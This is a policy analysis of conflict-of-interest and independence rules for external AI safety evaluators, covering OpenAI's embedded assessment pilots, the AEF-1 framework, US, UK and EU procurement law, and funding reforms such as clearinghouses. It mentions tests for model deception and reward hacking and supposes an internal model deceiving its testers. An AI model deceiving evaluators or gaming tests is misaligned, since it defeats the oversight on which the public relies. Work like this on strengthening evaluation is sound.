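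On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a program to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, among other subjects.

Transluce says its staff are to spend six weeks from early December examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose. Under the terms, they can use a few models and read the models' raw written reasoning.

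OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and workspace but doesn't pay it or its staff. METR takes no cash from AI companies. Apollo Research generally charges market rates, but it is less clear whether OpenAI is paying Apollo or Goodfire for these pilots.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. It has good reason to check for conflicts, since it wouldn't want someone who owns shares in a competitor reading its internal documents. But it could also use this power to reject a persistent critic by calling the criticism a conflict. In federal purchasing, the agency that relies on the advice makes this decision, not the company being assessed. Transluce also applies its own recusal rules.

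A cooling-off period can bar an assessor from joining OpenAI for some time after judging its models, which keeps the hope of a job there from influencing the assessment. It can also bar the assessor from joining a competitor, which mainly protects OpenAI's secrets. Transluce's policy has no cooling-off period, so any limit on its staff's later jobs would have to come from the agreement with OpenAI.

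**Publication.** Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its testers and the released models didn't, the public report would omit the deception. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes that OpenAI's staff and executives don't settle.

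Transluce will report which further access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo Research obtained a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with Sam Altman's offer of "employee level" access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

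### What the White House Accord requires

OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the Accord, including Anthropic, pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The strength of that pledge depends almost entirely on the meaning of "independent". Under Anthropic's published definition, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it is evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally.

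That definition would exclude an evaluator that holds Anthropic shares, but it would exclude one in which Anthropic holds shares only if the investment made the evaluator dependent. It also permits fees. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Losing one testing contract would hardly affect a firm of Accenture's size, so it depends less on the fee than a small nonprofit would. Under the Forum's letter, the amount of other business the two companies do together would matter more.

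### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's first article, published on November 28, 2026, was about the people and money behind the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. One example is Guidelight, whose chief executive had worked for OpenAI, a philanthropic fund and two research organizations with related funding. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity stood between them and their inspectors.

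People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. On December 3 he published a second article about the gaps he found in it.

Bak-Coleman first points out that the AEF-1 checklist question covers only simultaneous employment, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "No". By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. He names a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and contributed to a report covering OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. In another case, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion helped write a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o, a model he had worked on.

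The wording of the question supports this criticism. However, section 2.4 of AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant potential conflicts, and a recent job at the developer would surely be relevant. METR's disclosure of the job talks went beyond the literal question, and Bak-Coleman knows about the talks because METR published them. But despite the general duty, the checklist evidently omitted the former OpenAI employee's history. Adding a look-back period for disclosure would take evaluators almost no effort. Barring everyone who recently worked at a developer would be a much greater burden, because former employees know best how the companies operate.

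Bak-Coleman's next criticism concerns competitors. Section 2.2 bars control by the developer under test but doesn't expressly bar control by its competitors. Anthropic could therefore control an evaluator of OpenAI's models without breaching that section, although section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose the stake. Under the American heart associations' rules for medical guidelines, which Bak-Coleman offers as a model, a panel member with a tie to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

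Bak-Coleman gives Goodfire as an example. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment to continue. The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap by objecting to ownership or governance by frontier AI companies generally. The letter doesn't define ownership, so it's unclear whether a minority stake counts.

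Bak-Coleman also considers AEF-1 too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In a hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and then evaluates it with money from their father's charity. No specific question in the checklist would reveal the sister's shares, though the general duty to disclose might if the evaluator considered them a conflict. Transluce's mandatory recusal has a similar limit. It covers interests held through a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependent, so it usually wouldn't cover a sibling's shares.

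Friendship is even harder to cover in a checklist. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares METR's staff with accountants, whose profession would generally consider them conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. An accounting firm can usually assign someone else, but METR's specialists come from a small community in which many people know each other, so a strict rule about friendship might leave METR with no one to assign.

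Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address a developer's power to decide which evaluators it invites back. Section 2.2 would cover an evaluator's hopes for access next year only if "control" were read very broadly, and disclosing those hopes wouldn't remove the developer's leverage. The published terms of the OpenAI pilots support his argument. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce is writing its first report while it waits for better access. Transluce has promised to report each refusal, which makes it more embarrassing for OpenAI to withhold access as punishment, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant it.

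His last criticism is that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The items he quotes from section 2.4 cover stakes in the evaluator and the jobs of its staff, but not a donor's investments. The members' policies only partly fill this gap. METR's ban and Transluce's percentages both concern developers' employees, so neither covers a donor who owns a large stake in a developer but never worked for one.

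Under Subpart 9.5, a donor's investments would count as a conflict only if they could affect the evaluator's judgment, and a protester would need hard facts about the donor. A donor who supplied a third of an evaluator's budget and owned much of a developer would be a serious concern, but a hundred small donors who owned some technology shares would not. A sensible disclosure rule would therefore set minimums for both the donor's share of the evaluator's budget and the size of the donor's stake in the developer.

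### How these rules compare with Subpart 9.5

The voluntary rules produce more public information than federal purchasing does, but they give outsiders less power to act on it.

| | Subpart 9.5 | AEF-1 and the evaluators' policies | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a conflict is acceptable | The contracting officer | The evaluator | OpenAI approves the embedded staff; Transluce applies its own policy |
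| What becomes public | Usually little, unless a protest leads to a published decision | Potential conflicts, alongside the results; in Transluce's case, also yearly funding shares | The main terms, access requests and the AEF-1 conditions |
| What can happen after a breach | The agency can use the remedies in the contract, including termination | Mainly loss of reputation, or of donors and clients | Transluce can complain publicly or to the board's committee |

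If METR had not disclosed the job talks and a journalist had discovered them, METR might have lost donors, and Anthropic might have looked for another evaluator. Nobody could have ordered METR to repeat the work without the person involved in the talks. If METR had done the same assessment for the Commerce Department under the department's standard clause, and the job talks had counted as an organizational conflict, the department could have ended the contract and perhaps sought to bar METR from other contracts.

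A contracting officer can still use the voluntary rules. The officer could require an AEF-1 checklist with each bid, ask for the figures Transluce publishes, and write the evaluator's own recusal rules into its contract, so that breaking them would have legal consequences. The 2022 Act also requires the revised FAR to let officers consider professional standards that already bind a contractor, but an evaluator that can rewrite its policy at any time would have trouble arguing that the policy binds it.

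The difference in who judges the conflicts is harder to overcome. An evaluator may be too forgiving of its own conflicts, while an officer in a hurry may not look for them. Publishing conflicts guards against both failures only if an outsider reads the disclosures and knows enough to object.

### Government clients as a source of conflict

These voluntary rules mostly treat developers as the source of bias. The AEF-1 provisions on control and employment concern the developer under test and its competitors. The disclosures Transluce promises to publish with its findings include funding from developers and their employees, but there is no equivalent item for governments. It does refuse money from any funder that wants editorial control, which would include a government agency. METR publicly lists its funding from the British institute and its contract with the European AI Office, but its conflict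 commitment concerns assessments of companies.

Apollo Research's rules come closest to covering government clients. Apollo refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organizations for which it runs or expects to run evaluations. Read literally, this rule would stop it from accepting an unrelated grant from an agency that was also paying it to test models. But the rule appears in a passage about fair pay for testing, and Apollo may have had only developers in mind.

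A government client can create several kinds of bias. An evaluator that hopes for a larger contract might exaggerate a danger that officials already fear, or go easy on a model that the same government has just bought. It might also hesitate to criticize an agency's testing methods if that agency funds its research. If it works for several governments, advice that suits one could hurt its standing with another. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to cover all of these, but an evaluator that worked only from the specific questions about developers could easily overlook them.

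## Rules in Britain and the European Union

The conflict-of-interest rules in Britain's purchasing statute mainly cover the people who run a purchase for the government. The EU's rules also cover a bidder whose other work could affect how well it performs the contract, which is closer to the American idea of impaired objectivity.

### The Procurement Act 2023

Britain's *Procurement Act 2023* has applied to new purchases since February 24, 2025. Section 81 requires a public buyer to take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest and keep them under review. A conflict exists when a minister, or someone acting for the buyer in the purchase, has a personal, professional or financial interest that conflicts with that role. Anyone who influences the buyer's decisions counts as acting in the purchase.

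An official who owned shares in a bidder would therefore have a conflict. The hypothetical evaluator would not have one merely by bidding to test developer A's model while A was paying it $3 million a year, because in that purchase it would be acting for itself, not for the buyer.

The evaluator could still come under section 81 by advising the buyer. The UK government's *Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2024) includes external experts and consultants among the people whose interests may matter. UK AISI, the British government's model-testing body, would have to consider the evaluator's interests if it asked the evaluator to help design a tender or score the bids. Section 81 therefore covers part of the problem of biased ground rules, but it probably doesn't cover writing a safety test that officials later apply to a client's model, because that isn't a purchasing decision.

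Under section 82, the buyer must take all reasonable steps to keep a conflict from giving any supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage. The UK government suggests moving the conflicted person to other work, having more than one person score the bids, or giving all suppliers the same information at the same time. The buyer can also require a supplier to take steps, such as not hiring the consultancy that is advising the buyer. If the supplier refuses, or nothing can remove its unfair advantage, the buyer must exclude that supplier. Exclusion was optional under the previous rules. In exceptional cases, the buyer can still award a contract directly to an excluded supplier if it sees an overriding public interest, much as a US agency can grant a waiver.

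Section 83 requires the buyer to write a conflicts assessment before publishing a tender notice or, for a contract awarded without competition, a transparency notice. The assessment records each conflict and the buyer's response. It must also cover situations that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a conflict where none exists. The buyer must publicly confirm that it prepared the assessment, but doesn't have to publish it.

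The public may learn little about how a department assessed a conflict of interest. In April 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, announced a £720,000 contract with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to help produce the International AI Safety Report. Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025), the official notice, states that ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio as the report's chair and that Mila is his organization, and gives this link as a reason for awarding the contract without competition. The link may have been harmless, and the department was open about it. But the notice's entire entry on conflicts is a "Yes" confirming that the department had prepared or revised an assessment, so an outsider can't tell whether the assessment discussed Bengio.

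### UK AISI's contracts and grants

The Act's conflict duties cover only part of UK AISI's spending. They apply to contracts above a threshold, about £135,000 for services bought by central government, and the Act exempts many contracts for research meant to benefit the public. UK AISI could argue that much of its model testing is such research.

It has not always used that argument. Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) describes a plan to buy up to £19.5 million of research services under the Act, including model evaluations in chemistry, biology, cyber misuse and deception. The department invited suppliers to a meeting to help shape the plan. The Act requires a buyer that holds such meetings to make sure that attendees don't gain an unfair advantage.

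Other contracts fall outside the Act because of their timing. The government buys much of its AI work through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers who can bid for individual orders. Procurement Portal's *Which legal regime applies to my contract/my procurement?* explains that orders under a system that began before February 24, 2025 stay under the older regulations. The AI purchasing system began before that date, so its orders do too. The conflict rule in the older regulations also focuses on the buyer's staff.

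For an evaluator with developer clients, the contract terms matter more than either set of rules. The Crown Prosecution Service's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), another department's order from the AI list, includes the full standard terms. Under clause 32, the supplier must act to avoid any actual or potential conflict of interest and promptly report any that happens or is expected. The buyer can then end the contract immediately or take any other steps it thinks necessary.

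This clause could cover the hypothetical evaluator's income from developers, because it applies to the supplier itself. UK AISI would not have to show that the income had biased any result. But under this clause, as under the US Commerce Department's, the supplier first decides what to report.

UK AISI has used these standard terms for work close to model testing. In October 2024, it gave the London company Faculty a £298,630 order to study how attackers could get around the safeguards of frontier AI systems. The order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), applies a later version of the standard terms and lists the special terms as "None". DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6* (2025), a £348,959 order to RAND Europe for monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure, leaves the special terms blank.

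A second order to Faculty, set out in DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6* of December 20, 2024, includes a special term that gives UK AISI ownership of the intellectual property. Faculty must give notice before reusing it, and UK AISI can refuse with reasonable justification. UK AISI could use this term to stop Faculty from selling material from a government test to a developer, but not from giving informal advice.

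The most specific conflict term is in a contract for legal advice. DSIT's *Framework Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Call-Off Schedules)* (2024) requires UK AISI and the law firm Dentons to agree, for each task, how to manage conflicts and how to handle confidential information that could create conflicts later. Law firms are used to such terms because their professional rules already restrict work for clients with opposing interests. Agreeing terms for each task would also suit model testing, where an evaluator may have a conflict over one developer's model but not another's.

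Some of UK AISI's suppliers have ties to developers. In early 2024 it hired Pattern Labs without competition for cyber evaluation and advice, for £293,151 after an amendment (Contracts Finder, 2024). Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026 Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty. Anthropic is now paying Accenture to embed evaluators. If Faculty took another testing order on the standard terms, it would have to consider whether its new owner's work for Anthropic created a conflict it had to report.

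Genuine grants fall outside sections 81 to 83, because the Act covers contracts in which a supplier provides goods, services or works for payment. If UK AISI's funding for METR is a genuine grant, the Act's conflict duties don't apply to it. But the government's model grant agreement forbids recipients from doing anything that conflicts with their obligations under the grant, and requires them to have procedures for managing conflicts. As in the United States, a payment called a grant may still count as a contract if the government is really buying a fixed set of tests.

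Money can also reach evaluators through an intermediary. UK AISI paid a company called Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Purchasing law governed the choice of Smarter Society, but any conflict-of-interest duties on the evaluators it paid would have to come from the fund's own terms.

### Professional conflicting interests in Commission tenders

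The EU's Financial Regulation governs spending from the EU budget, including the European Commission's purchases. It distinguishes a conflict of interests, which concerns officials and others who manage the money, from a professional conflicting interest, which arises when a bidder's past or current work affects its ability to perform the contract properly. Before awarding a contract, the Commission must check that the chosen bidder has no professional conflicting interest that could harm its performance.

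An evaluator paid by developers could fail this check, but it has not always been strict. In 2020, the Commission hired the asset manager BlackRock for €280,000 to study how banking rules should treat environmental and social risks. BlackRock invests in banks and in companies that such rules could affect. Members of the European Parliament and campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have examined BlackRock's interests more rigorously, but put much of the blame on unclear rules. The EU addressed professional conflicting interests more explicitly when it revised the Financial Regulation in 2024.

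The same check applies to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In 2025, the office invited bids for €9.08 million of technical assistance on AI safety. Five of the six lots covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents. METR holds one of the office's contracts.

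Under the Commission's usual tender terms, a bidder signs a declaration that it has no professional conflicting interests that could harm its performance. The standard contract requires the winner to prevent such interests, report any that arise and correct the situation. The Commission can demand further measures. Under a framework contract, where the Commission orders work piece by piece, it can also decline to give the contractor a particular job.

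Splitting the work into lots makes some conflicts easier to manage. If the hypothetical evaluator advised developer A on chemical safety, the Commission would have good reason to exclude it from tests of chemical risk. The evaluator could more safely build the testing software, as long as it didn't also choose the tasks or score the answers.

### Independent experts under Article 92

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, or to judge whether the model complies with the Act when the developer's information isn't enough. The Commission can appoint experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise, be able to work objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

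The words "any provider" make the condition strict. The hypothetical evaluator would seem to fail it even if the Commission wanted to test a model from developer C, which has never paid the evaluator.

The Commission's draft implementing rules of March 12, 2026 are more flexible. Uuk (2026) describes their criteria in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Commission would have to consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts during the previous 12 months, but it could still appoint an expert who had some of these ties. Since implementing rules can't lower a standard set in the Act, a developer could argue in court that such an expert wasn't independent.

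Uuk also criticizes the draft for leaving out research funding, access to computing and seats on advisory boards, and for not requiring experts to declare their interests. The Commission already requires declarations from its scientific panel on AI. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering five years. Both agencies publish the declarations.

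Uuk proposes to ban current ties to any provider immediately but to phase in limits on past ties, because there are still few qualified people. Until August 2, 2028, for example, an engineer who had left developer A ten months earlier could serve right away. After that date, the old job would disqualify such an engineer from every evaluation until 12 months after the engineer left A. For the two years after that, the Commission would weigh the job only if it was testing A's model. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after their appointment before working for a provider.

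The ban on current ties would exclude more of the evaluators available to the Commission than the limits on past jobs would. It would cover computing arrangements, so METR and AVERI would probably have to give up their free tokens or credits before they could serve. Evaluators could replace these with donations or public money, but until they did, the ban would exclude much of the present field.

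Under the draft, an expert would not need the developer's goodwill for the evaluation itself, because the Commission could demand the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the same access that the developer's employees have. It could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal the tests.

### Evaluators hired under the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet the AI Act's safety duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer must test a model for systemic risks itself and also have independent external evaluators test it.

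The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets. The Code treats evaluators as independent if, broadly, they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. It is debatable whether the invented evaluator depends on A in this sense, since it could survive losing a quarter of its income, but not easily. Dependence on a rival developer doesn't appear to count against independence.

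Under the Code, a developer can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe. It can also skip it if an early search finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is sensible in a small field, but the developer runs the search and decides who is qualified. The Code also requires developers to give some independent evaluators free access after a model's release. This access is less of a favor when the developer has promised a regulator that it will provide it, although the developer still has some choice over who receives it.

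### The international network's guidance

Government testing bodies have so far concentrated on technical methods, though they could have agreed on a common conflict-of-interest rule. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Britain, the EU and the United States. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document is addressed to outside evaluators but has no guidance on their conflicts of interest, their independence or who should pay them. It advises evaluators who test for private firms to consider business objectives when choosing measurements, but it does not discuss those objectives as a source of bias.

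Some of its technical advice would still limit what a biased evaluator could do. It advises evaluators to state in advance what they want to measure, keep full logs, and record every change to their prompts and the reason for it. They should typically use 70 to 80 percent of the questions to refine their methods and report results only from a separate 20 to 30 percent. An evaluator that followed this advice would find it harder to try several scoring methods and report the one that suited a client. A reviewer with the logs could also see how hard the evaluator had tried to draw out a dangerous ability.

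The network's next documents may not address conflicts of interest either. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes plans for more guidance on evaluation methods, especially for AI agents, but mentions no work on conflicts.

### Comparison with the United States

| | United States, Subpart 9.5 | Britain | EU, Commission contracts | EU, Article 92 experts |
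|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is working for both developers and government presumed to be a conflict? | No; the contracting officer examines the facts | No; the Act mainly covers people acting for the buyer, and contract terms cover the supplier | No; the Commission asks whether other work could harm performance | Close to it in the Act, which requires independence from any provider; the draft rules only weigh ties |
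| Who must disclose? | The bidder, if the notice or clause requires it | The buyer must look for conflicts; the supplier reports them under its contract | The bidder in its declaration, then the contractor | Nobody, under the March 2026 draft |
| Who can challenge? | Actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest | Suppliers that suffer or risk a loss; others only through judicial review | Losing bidders in the EU's General Court; EU citizens and residents through the Ombudsman | Probably the developer, if a decision is addressed to it |

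A citizen can complain to the Ombudsman without having lost a contract. A citizen worried that an evaluator also works for developers could therefore start an inquiry into a Commission contract, but could not file a bid protest in the United States. In Britain, that citizen would have to seek judicial review and first show a sufficient interest in the case. However, the Ombudsman can't cancel contracts, and BlackRock kept its contract.

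Developers also have a stronger position under Article 92 than in the United States, where they can't protest the choice of an evaluator. If the Commission fined developer B after an evaluation by an expert with ties to developer A, B could ask the EU courts to annul the decision and cite those ties as evidence. The Commission therefore has a reason to collect declarations of interest even if its rules don't require them.

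## Changing who pays the evaluator and who assigns the work

Disclosure, firewalls and recusal mostly leave developers free to choose their evaluators and, in many cases, to pay them. Under several proposals, someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. The strongest evidence that this could change what evaluators report comes from pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

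Since 1996, many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly audit by a private firm. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while proper testing at a textile factory, the most common kind, cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

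Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was the 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to file these audits. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
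- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

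Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, and many of these were only just below the limit. The package cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors can't explain the result.

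Factories in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was slightly over. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average drop is also partly due to a few very high readings in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

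The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes reinforce each other. For example, paying auditors from a central pool helps little if a plant can still choose a lenient one. The regulator later adopted much of the system. It required random assignment from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

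The comparison within audit firms is the part most relevant to AI testing because it shows that an organization can report differently about two clients when only its incentives differ. An evaluator that earns three times as much from developer A as from developer B might do the same.

The re-checks are much harder to copy for AI systems. A second laboratory can test the same chimney and get a result most people would accept as true. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend. If a second evaluator finds a dangerous ability that the first one missed, the first may have been biased, less skilled or unlucky. A bonus for matching the second result could also lead evaluators to guess what the re-checker will find.

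Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, hundreds of plants and a regulator that could close plants, while AI testing has few qualified evaluators and few leading developers. An 80 percent fall in misleading findings would therefore be an optimistic forecast for AI testing. The experiment also provides little evidence about evaluators that depend on developers for access but not for money.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

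A credit rating is more like an evaluator's report than a pollution reading is, because it is a judgment about whether a borrower will repay. Investors used to pay the American rating agencies. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

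*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the higher ratings more favorably. It finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. This may be because an issuer that pays for a rating also tells the agency more about its business.

Both effects could occur in AI testing. A fee might make an evaluator slightly too lenient, and the relationship might also lead the developer to share more with it. The second effect could be larger for AI than for bonds, because investors can study a company's published accounts, while outsiders can learn very little about an unreleased model without the developer's help. A reform that changed who pays but didn't secure access could make the evaluator more neutral while leaving it less to examine.

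In the bond study, Jiang and colleagues could detect the change at S&P because another agency had rated the same bonds. Similarly, if two AI evaluators with different sources of income regularly tested the same models, a consistent difference in their findings would be a warning sign, even if nobody knew the correct result.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support a group of accredited auditors. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for accreditation, help new auditors enter the market and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning audits. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

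The developer would therefore pay the clearinghouse, which would pay the auditor, and the developer would no longer choose the auditor. In the hypothetical case, A could not punish a harsh report by giving its $3 million to a competing auditor.

One weakness of the scheme is that developers "opt in", so A could still leave. Suppose developers pay the clearinghouse $40 million a year, including $8 million from A and $4 million from B. The hypothetical evaluator receives a tenth of the total, or $4 million, the same amount that A and B together pay it directly now. If a harsh report made A 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the evaluator would expect to lose $160,000 a year, compared with $600,000 under the present arrangement.

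But the clearinghouse itself would expect to lose $1.6 million. Most of the pressure would have moved from the evaluator to the clearinghouse, which might start sending A the more lenient auditors. Drawing auditors at random and publishing every assignment would each make this harder. Requiring developers to pay fees for several years after they leave would reduce the clearinghouse's motive to favor A. Compulsory fees would remove the threat of lost fees entirely, but developers could still lobby over which auditors the clearinghouse accredits.

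The body could also come under political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the technical work. A clearinghouse under federal oversight would be exposed to some of the same problems. An administration that wanted a favored developer to look safe, or a disfavored one to look dangerous, could pressure the officials who accredit and assign auditors.

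Random assignment could also waste scarce expertise, since an evaluator that specializes in deception by AI models may know little about chemical weapons. The clearinghouse could draw only from auditors qualified in the relevant field, but random selection gives limited protection if only two or three qualify. With frequent changes, each new team would also have to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, and that advice seems to fit AI testing well.

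If the clearinghouse bought audits for the government's own use, Subpart 9.5 would normally apply, and a contracting officer would still have to examine each auditor's other income. If a private nonprofit ran the scheme and paid the auditors, it would need its own rules for examining that income.

### A fund that developers pay into together

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a private version. Leading developers would each contribute a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 percent, to a fund. A company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate any that had worked with one company for a set period.

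The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

Their model is the German inspection association that became the first TÜV. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded it to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. It shows that companies will sometimes pay for inspectors they don't individually control. But AI developers have a weaker reason to want a strict inspector. A boiler owner stood to lose a building and perhaps his life in an explosion, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people other than its developer.

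Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contribution, because a developer that rents its computers may record much less of it than one that builds data centers, even if their models are equally capable. Basing contributions on total computing spending would treat the two more equally.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. The hypothetical evaluator needs 16 staff-months and charges about $1.33 million to test one model. Repeating one test in five, as in Gujarat, would raise the average cost per model to $1.6 million. Five companies paying $10 million each a year could fund testing for about 31 models annually.

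Those tests would occupy about 50 people full time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier models. A large fund might at first mainly bid up their salaries. It would help more in the long run if it also paid to train new evaluators.

Some investigations cost much more than a standard test. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. OpenAI was involved in the incident. A pooled fund could have bought the tokens, so that METR didn't have to depend on the company it was investigating for computing.

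### Donors, government staff and insurers

Donation-only funding would go slightly further than METR's present arrangement. An evaluator would no longer risk losing a fee over a harsh report, but the developer would normally still decide which evaluators get access. If the invented evaluator replaced its $4 million in developer fees with gifts, donors would supply two-thirds of its income instead of a third. A single large donor could then have more influence over it than A has now.

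Donors may also own shares in developers, as critics of AEF-1 have pointed out. The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, and that its founder, Miles Brundage, said these donors want more accountability. They may well want it, but they might be less supportive if it led to a harsh report on their own employer.

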